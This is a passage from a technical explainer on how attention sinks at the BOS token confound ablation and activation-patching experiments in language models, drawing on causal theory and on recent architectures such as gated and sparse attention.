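Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace mainly serves the attention sink. To test whether it does anything else, Kuleshova and colleagues left the BOS token unchanged in every experiment. They gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64, and swapped the dark components at later positions between sequences. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the repeated half fell by up to 95%, although in most layers the same kind of intervention had little effect on the loss on ordinary text. The effect was smaller in Llama.

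Their control is stronger than ablating an ordinary position. For each group of layers, they looked for other directions whose disruption raised the loss on Wikipedia text by the same amount. If task performance drops more than it does under this control, general damage cannot explain the difference.

The next table shows results for layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, with components shuffled among the positions after BOS. In NQ-Swap, a passage contradicts a fact the model learned in training, and the score is the percentage of examples on which the model prefers the passage's answer. Cities consists of yes/no questions without a passage.

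| | No intervention | Matched control | Dark subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, needs the passage | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Cities, needs stored knowledge | 100% | 83% | 99% |

The dark subspace therefore helps this model use its context. A broken sink can't explain the result, because the first position never changed. In Llama, the NQ-Swap score fell from 83% to 65%, while the control raised it to 87%. Cancedda's swap experiment probably didn't reveal this role because it measured average loss, which can hide a large effect on one ability. Experimenters who find that a component maintains the sink should still test its effect on the task while exempting the first position from the intervention.

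In the last layers, the dark subspace also affects the prediction directly. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final residual stream in ten models, either within this subspace or along random directions. Changes within the subspace moved the logits less overall than random changes of equal length, but altered the prediction several times as much because they changed the differences between the most likely tokens. No attention block follows the final residual stream, so a change to the first position there cannot affect any other position. If an ablation after the last attention block harms the prediction at a later position, a broken sink is therefore not the cause.

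A control can also rule out a likely explanation. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) examines why a weight matrix containing a super weight is hard to compress. Restoring the super weight alone took a rank of at least 1,500, which suggested that the super weight caused the difficulty. But a layer without a super weight gave qualitatively the same results, so the difficulty must have a more general cause.

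### Damage short of collapse

A model with a weakened sink may still be able to predict text while more information leaks between positions. Barbero and colleagues measured this leakage in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a paragraph about Shakespeare. Both versions had the same number of tokens, so they could compare the vectors at each position and layer. Removing the BOS token made the changed word affect the vectors much more and spread attention more evenly.

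They explain this by deriving an upper limit on how much a small change at one token can affect another token's final vector. Each route between the two tokens contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Suppose each layer has one head that gives the sink 95% of its attention. All other tokens then share 5%, so the routes that take two attention steps through another token contribute at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 in total. Without the sink, that total could reach 1. The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can also alter them.

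The Gemma model in this experiment can barely predict text without its BOS token, so the experiment does not show mild damage. But the same measurement would work in a model that is only slightly damaged, where the task score is most misleading.

Suppose another ablation lowers the invented model's logit difference from 3.0 to 2.2 and raises its loss on unrelated text by only 0.1. This could mean that the ablated component contributes moderately to the task, or that the ablation only weakened the sink, so that the heads that attend to "Mary" now also attend to "John" and other words. The second explanation is likely if exempting the first position from the ablation brings the difference back to 3.0.

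The perturbation test can provide further evidence. The experimenter changes "shops" to another single-token place, with and without the ablation, and records how much the vectors at later positions change. If the change spreads much further in the ablated model, and exempting the first position from the ablation prevents this, the ablation has weakened the sink's control over mixing.

### What a paper should report

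Miller and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores reflect the ablation method as well as the circuit, and ask researchers to be precise about what they claim. Their six choices, such as the replacement value and the token positions, are a good starting point. For readers to judge whether a broken sink affected the result, a paper should also include:

- one complete tokenized prompt, including any BOS token or padding
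- the positions of sinks and massive activations in the intact model, with the threshold and prompt length behind any sink score
- whether the ablation includes the first position and, for a mean, which prompts and positions went into it
- the raw task scores of the intact and ablated models, and of the fully ablated model if the paper reports faithfulness
- the loss on ordinary text before and after the ablation
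- the task score and the loss with the first position exempt
- the control, and whether it matches the ablation in size, in position or in general damage

A paper could report most of this in a few sentences, such as these for the invented MLP: "We zeroed the MLP's output at all 15 positions, including BOS. The logit difference fell from 3.0 to 0.0, and loss on web text rose from 3.2 to 9.4. When we exempted BOS, the logit difference was 2.6 and the loss was 3.3."

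## What each convention lets you conclude about causes

The replacement value in an ablation determines which claim about cause and effect the result supports. Resample ablation tests whether a difference between the chosen prompts affects the answer through a component. Zero ablation tests whether the model still works without the component. At the first position, these tests can give opposite results that are both correct.

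### Two causal questions

The MLP that writes the massive activations is the clearest case. If every prompt starts with the same BOS token, this MLP's output at the first position never varies, so replacing it with the output from another prompt changes nothing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in LLaMA3-8B that zeroing an early MLP's output at that position can remove the sink from every layer. Losing the sink can leave a model unable to predict any text.

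A small invented model shows how both results can be right. It completes sentences with "Mary" or "John", and the difference between the two logits is

logit difference = k · n

where k is 1 if the attention sink works and 0 if it doesn't, and n comes from heads that look up the name. On prompts where the right answer is "Mary", n is 3, and where it is "John", n is −3. The table shows the logit difference on a "Mary" prompt, with replacements from a "John" prompt in the resampling column.

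| Part of the model | No intervention | Resampling | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP that maintains the sink | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Heads that look up the name | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| MLP with no role in the task | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Zeroing alone cannot distinguish the sink from the name lookup, and resampling alone cannot distinguish it from an MLP that does nothing, but the two results together identify all three.

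In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces such tests to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if it would occur with the cause but not without it. It is obvious what "without" means when a rock breaks a window, but for an activation the experimenter has to choose a value to represent the absence of the cause, and the two ablations use different values.

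Mueller counts an activation as counterfactual if the component would not naturally take that value on the given input. By this definition, resampling the first position with a fixed BOS token is not a counterfactual intervention, because the replacement is the natural value. The blank column at the BOS token in a patching sweep is therefore no evidence that the position has no causal effect, since the sweep never tested it.

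The wording of a conclusion should match the test. Resampling the sink's MLP at the first position supports a statement such as "The difference between these prompts does not reach the answer through this output." Zeroing it supports "With its current weights, the model cannot predict text without this output." Neither result shows that the MLP is irrelevant or that it helps find the name.

### What leaving out the first position assumes

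Many experimenters keep the first position at its clean value or exclude it from the circuit. Either choice can be sensible, but readers may draw several conclusions from it, some of which are false.

**The first position carries no information about the prompt.** This is correct if every prompt starts with the same token and the causal mask is intact, because every activation there then depends on that token alone. Zhu and colleagues measured the variation directly in two models that process images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They calculated how far the vector at the first position lies from its average over many inputs, relative to the length of that average:

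dispersion = mean of ‖x − x̄‖ / ‖x̄‖

In the unmodified models, the vector was nearly the same on every input.

**The first position may still play a part in the task.** The task can depend on that position's activations even if they are constant, and the prompt can still control how much each head reads from them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide evidence of such control in 7-billion-parameter models that they trained with learned gates on the attention output. Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 as they varied what the gates could depend on.

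| What sets the gate | Share of heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current residual stream, a gate per channel | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current residual stream, a gate per head | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current residual stream, one gate per token | 31.2% | 316 |
| A learned constant for each head | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| The token's position | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 |

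Sinks nearly disappeared only when each head or channel had its own gate and the gate could respond to the context. A constant gate hardly reduced them. The researchers conclude that sinks themselves act as context-dependent gates. Heads vary how much they attend to the first position, even though the vector there is fixed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues likewise found that attention to BOS in the middle layers of Pythia 410M varied between prompts, while the amount of mixing in the early layers hardly varied.

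An experimenter who leaves the first position clean can conclude only that the circuit is sufficient for the task together with a working sink. Every head in the circuit still receives the usual keys and values from that position, including heads that would fail without them. These keys and values are the same on every prompt, so they don't give away the answer, but they are part of what makes the circuit work.

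Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters of the model. This suggests that an honest report of such a circuit would include the keys and values at the first position as stored constants, along with the circuit's heads and MLPs. In Llama-3-8B, these constants amount to 65,536 numbers (32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, and 128 numbers in each key and each value).

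**A minimal circuit can leave out the MLPs that build the sink.** This is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the model outputs "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another, but not if the aim is to explain how the model gets from input to output. Mueller describes a trade-off between short and complete explanations, and recommends keeping some components that affect the answer only through other components.

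One of Mueller's examples shows how to find them. An earlier study of Pythia 70M had produced a circuit for continuing numbered lists. It included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained what activated it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. The new circuit contained layer 0 features for particular numbers, layer 1 features for sequences of numbers, and layer 2 features for increasing sequences.

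An experimenter could look for the components that produce the attention sink in the same way, using attention to the first position as the target. Resampling would find components that change the queries or the other tokens' keys, since both affect the share of attention that the first position receives. It would miss the components that build the first position's own key, because that key is the same in every prompt. Finding those requires a replacement value that differs from the original, such as zeros or the activation of an ordinary token.

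The result may not hold for prompts without a BOS token, because the sink may then be elsewhere, such as at the first full stop in Oh and colleagues' test of Mistral-7B. An experimenter who exempts only the first position would then ablate the sink along with everything else.

Mistral also illustrates a problem for counterfactual tests that philosophers call preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Suzy's throw caused the breakage, but the breakage does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. The BOS token in Mistral is like Suzy's rock. It is the sink when present, but removing it barely affects the model's loss because the full stop becomes the sink instead.

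If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it alone, the breaking is overdetermined. Removing just one throw changes nothing, so testing one cause at a time misses both. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of redundancy in a large language model. A prompt with a doubled BOS token would be an easy place to look, since both tokens can carry the same massive activations. Mueller suggests ablating components in combination and adding an activation where it is normally absent. For BOS, this would mean ablating both tokens at once, and writing massive activations at an ordinary word to see whether it becomes an attention sink.

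To extend a result to prompts without a BOS token, an experimenter has to locate the sink again, recompute any means and repeat the ablations. The heads that look up a name may well be the same with and without the token. Peng and colleagues note that developers have not agreed on whether to train with a BOS token, so both kinds of prompt will remain common.

### Is the sink a background condition?

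A fire investigator who finds a short circuit will report it as the cause of the fire and not mention oxygen, although the fire needed both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* discusses how causes differ from background conditions like oxygen. If the sink is also a background condition, a description of the circuit can reasonably leave it out.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed an influential account of such cases in the 1960s. The short circuit could not have burned the house down alone, but it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough. Another set, with lightning or arson in place of the short circuit, could also have burned the house down. Mackie called a cause of this kind an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

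Oxygen meets this definition too, so the definition does not explain why the investigator leaves it out. Mackie explained the omission with the idea of a causal field, the range of cases that someone has in mind when asking for a cause. The investigator wants to know why the house burned today and not yesterday. Oxygen was present on both days, so it cannot explain the difference.

In an activation-patching experiment, the set of prompts serves as the causal field. If all the prompts start with a BOS token, the same activations appear at the first position in every case, so resampling rules them out as causes before any measurement. This is useful because the sink there supports almost everything a model does, and including its machinery in every circuit would not show what distinguishes one task from another.

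The field can also change. In a workshop that normally keeps oxygen out, an oxygen leak would be the cause of a fire. Similarly, the sink becomes a candidate cause if an experimenter compares prompts with and without a BOS token, or an intact model with one that has lost a crucial weight. Whether the sink is in the background therefore depends on the comparison.

One good objection to treating the sink as background, the way a fire investigator treats oxygen, is that the model's own weights produce the sink, whereas oxygen is not part of the house. A researcher who wants to know how the model works therefore has to explain the sink, and if every circuit leaves it out, no circuit study will ever explain it.

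The other objection is that the sink's influence varies between prompts. The induction head in the earlier four-token example gives BOS 97% of its attention when there is no repetition to match and 60% when there is one. By Mackie's criterion, this variation is a difference within the field, so it could be a cause rather than a constant background condition.

The second objection suggests treating the first position's activations as background when the BOS token is fixed, and attention from later positions to the first as a candidate cause. An experimenter can then keep the first position clean and still patch queries, attention weights and head outputs at later positions.

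The purpose of the study also matters. Mueller suggests that knowing which components directly affect a model's performance may be enough for editing or pruning it. But the test used to find those components must be able to detect the sink. Someone who deleted every MLP that scored zero under resampling might delete the one that creates the massive activations.

### Is zeroing too unnatural to be evidence?

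The usual objection to zero ablation is that it gives the model values it would never compute, so a failure may only show that the model cannot handle such values. Mueller notes that researchers generally do not consider zeroing principled, except for units that are normally zero. Sparse autoencoder features are one example, because a sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a combination of a few active features and leaves the rest at zero.

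When the BOS token is fixed, an activation at the first position has the same value on every input, so there is no other natural value to substitute. Testing whether the model's behavior depends on that value therefore requires an unnatural one, and an experimenter who rejects all unnatural values cannot run the test.

Averages can be unnatural too. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations are spread evenly around a circle. Their mean is the center, a combination that never occurs on any input. At a fixed BOS token, the mean is natural because it equals the original value, so substituting it tests nothing.

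Whether unnatural values count also determines whether an experimenter can chain separate findings together. Suppose one experiment shows that an MLP affects the residual stream at the first position, and another shows that the answer depends on that residual stream. Mueller warns that the answer still may not depend on the MLP. Similarly, a boulder rolling toward a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the boulder does not cause the hiker's survival.

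Mueller cites two conditions that together guarantee that a causal chain holds. The intermediate variable must lie on every path from the cause to the effect, and the cause must be able to set that variable to any of its possible values. The sink's MLP meets both conditions if the experimenter allows outputs that no prompt produces. Its output at the first position can influence the answer only through the residual stream there, and because the MLP adds its output to that stream, a suitable output could set the stream to any vector. If only natural outputs count, the MLP has a single possible output at that position, so nothing can depend on it.

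Some unnatural values are more informative than others, so it helps to compare several. An experimenter can gradually lower the massive activations, replace them with values from an ordinary token, or remove the BOS token from the text, which involves no artificial activations. Owen and colleagues found that omitting the BOS token destroys Gemma-7B's predictions, as does zeroing the massive activations, so the collapse is not specific to zeroing. In Mistral-7B, only zeroing destroys the predictions, because the model forms its sink at another position when the BOS token is missing.

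The use of zeros also cannot explain most of the damage in LLaMA2 models, because Sun, Chen and colleagues saw no damage when they zeroed activations of median size.

The objection does limit what we can conclude from a collapse. A collapse shows that the trained weights depend on the sink, but not that the task or the architecture does. Shi and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning a model with its sink zeroed, and the gated models in the table above predict text equally well with almost no sinks.

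### When the first position can read the prompt

The assumptions in this section rest on the usual transformer design, and some newer methods change it. BOS Summary, the method that Zhu and colleagues introduced, makes the first position depend on the prompt. It needs no training. In one chosen layer, while the model processes the prompt, the first position may attend to every prompt token instead of only to itself:

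output(0) = Σ weight(0, j) · v(j), summing over all prompt tokens j

All other positions keep the usual causal mask. Later layers then carry a summary of the prompt at a position that most heads already attend to. On a set of reading and reasoning tests, this raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B to 60.9, compared with 57.3 for the best alternative.

The researchers tested what information the first position had gained by trying to match each modified BOS vector to the input it came from, out of 500 inputs. At the best layer, they matched the right input 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. Dispersion rose to about the level of an ordinary token in the first model and above it in the second.

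The sink also weakened, with average attention to the first position falling by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL. Llama still improved more over the best alternative than Qwen3-VL did (3.6 points against 1.4), so the benefit cannot come only from freeing attention for other tokens. The information at the first position may also matter, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

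With BOS Summary switched on, the first position carries information about the prompt from the chosen layer onward, so an experimenter has to treat it like any other informative position. Resampling it transfers a summary of the other prompt, and restoring it from a clean run may restore the answer. Fixing it at a clean value is no longer neutral, because that would leak information about the clean prompt into a corrupted run. The experimenter should also report the chosen layer, since Zhu and colleagues selected it separately for each model and benchmark.

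The change also lets information about later tokens reach earlier ones through the first position. As a result, in the layers above the chosen one, two prompts no longer have identical activations before the first token where they differ. A circuit graph needs new edges from every prompt token to the first position in the chosen layer.

If an experimenter checks for general damage by computing the loss on a passage in a single pass, the first position already contains information about the tokens that the model is supposed to predict. The experimenter should instead compute the loss on a continuation that lies outside the summarized prompt.

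### When the model has another way to switch heads off

Other designs leave the first position constant but give it less to do. In gated attention, the model multiplies each head's result by a gate between 0 and 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, gives the formula as

output = sigmoid(X · W_gate) ⊙ attention(Q, K, V)

where X is the input to the attention block, W_gate is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. An idle head can close its gate instead of attending to the sink. According to Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Qiu and colleagues reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% this way in a 15-billion-parameter model. The average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94.

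When a head's gate is computed from the current position's residual stream, the first position still stays constant, because its gate depends only on its own vector. Resampling there therefore still changes nothing. The gate does change how an experimenter recognizes an idle head and switches it off. A head may attend strongly to the text while its gate is nearly closed, so the size of its gated output is a better guide to whether it is idle than its attention map.

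When such a head is idle, its gate is usually closed, so BOS ablation is no longer the natural way to silence it. Setting the gate to zero makes the head's output zero, so zero ablation here uses a value close to one the model produces itself. When patching a head changes the answer, the experimenter can patch the gate and the attention weights separately to see which one accounts for the change.

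You can't tell from an architecture's name whether its sinks are gone. Qiu and colleagues still found 30.1% of attention on the first token when all heads shared one gate score. In models of about a million parameters, Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the published effect of gating. The sink score therefore needs to be measured in each model.

They also describe Kimi K3, which combines 24 gated attention layers with 69 linear attention layers. A linear layer has no softmax. It stores information from earlier tokens in a running state, which it partly erases at each new token. An experimenter therefore has no attention weight to force onto BOS and has to change what the first token writes into the state instead.

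The GPT OSS models have a built-in sink of the kind described earlier, a learned number b in each head's softmax:

weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s(i, k))), summing over all k ≤ i

The weights on the real tokens now add up to less than one. The first position's weight on itself is no longer exactly one, but it still depends only on that position's own vector and on b, so the position's activations remain the same on every prompt.

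The learned term can reduce the effect of removing a head's sink at the first position. In the earlier example, the first position had a score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens had a score of 0. Masking the first position raised the combined weight of the others from 4.7% to 100%. If the head also has a learned term of 6, their combined weight rises only from 2.4% to 4.7%. A small effect from masking the first position therefore does not show that the head can work without any sink.

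Yet GPT OSS still has sinks at the BOS token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the learned term has no value vector. The term can absorb attention but cannot add a constant vector to the output, so the model may still use BOS for that. An experimenter could test this hypothesis by deleting the BOS token's contribution after the softmax.

For these models, the experimenter should record the attention weight on the learned term as well as on the tokens. Code that recalculates attention from the scores must include the learned term, and code that rescales the token weights to add up to one will change the model's behavior. Setting b to −∞ removes the term and tests whether the model needs it. Switching a head off could mean sending all its attention to the learned term, which gives an output of zero, or to BOS, which gives a constant vector. The head's behavior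 on prompts where it is idle shows which output is closer to normal.

### When the model keeps only a few attention connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further so that their heads would use as few connections between tokens as possible. Each connection has an on-off switch, and its probability of being on is

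p(i, j) = sigmoid(q(i) · k(j))

where q(i) is the query and k(j) the key. The model computes the softmax as usual and then sets the weights of the switched-off connections to zero. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. The sparse model attends to BOS mainly in the first three layers and hardly at all from layer 5 onward, whereas the original continues to do so throughout the later layers.

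A head can now output nothing by switching off all its connections, so it has less need for a sink. But near-zero attention to BOS after the switches does not prove that BOS is safe to remove, because the switches act after the softmax and BOS still counts in the softmax denominator. Suppose the softmax gives BOS 90% and a name 5%, and only the connection to the name is on. Removing BOS before the softmax would raise the weight on the name to 50%, ten times its normal value. Experimenters should therefore check the weights both before and after the switches.

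Zeroing the key at the first position makes the dot product zero, and sigmoid(0) is 0.5, so every connection to BOS has an even chance of being on, including those the model had learned to keep off. To cut these connections cleanly, the experimenter should turn off the switches directly. If the software draws the switches at random, the original and patched runs also need the same draws, or a patch that changes nothing could appear to have an effect.

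Circuits can be much smaller in sparse models. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one to account for 90% of the preference for the right answer on a copying task. They ranked heads by resampling, then replaced those outside the circuit with zeros or means and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. The choice of replacement may affect the comparison, because zeroing an idle head in the original model can remove a constant vector that it reads from BOS, while an idle head in the sparse model may already output zero. Reporting both replacements for both models would show how much of the difference is due to this choice.

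The smaller circuits describe the sparse model, but not necessarily the original. On two standard tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. To explain the original model, an experimenter can take hypotheses from the sparse circuit but has to test them again in the original, with its sink in place.
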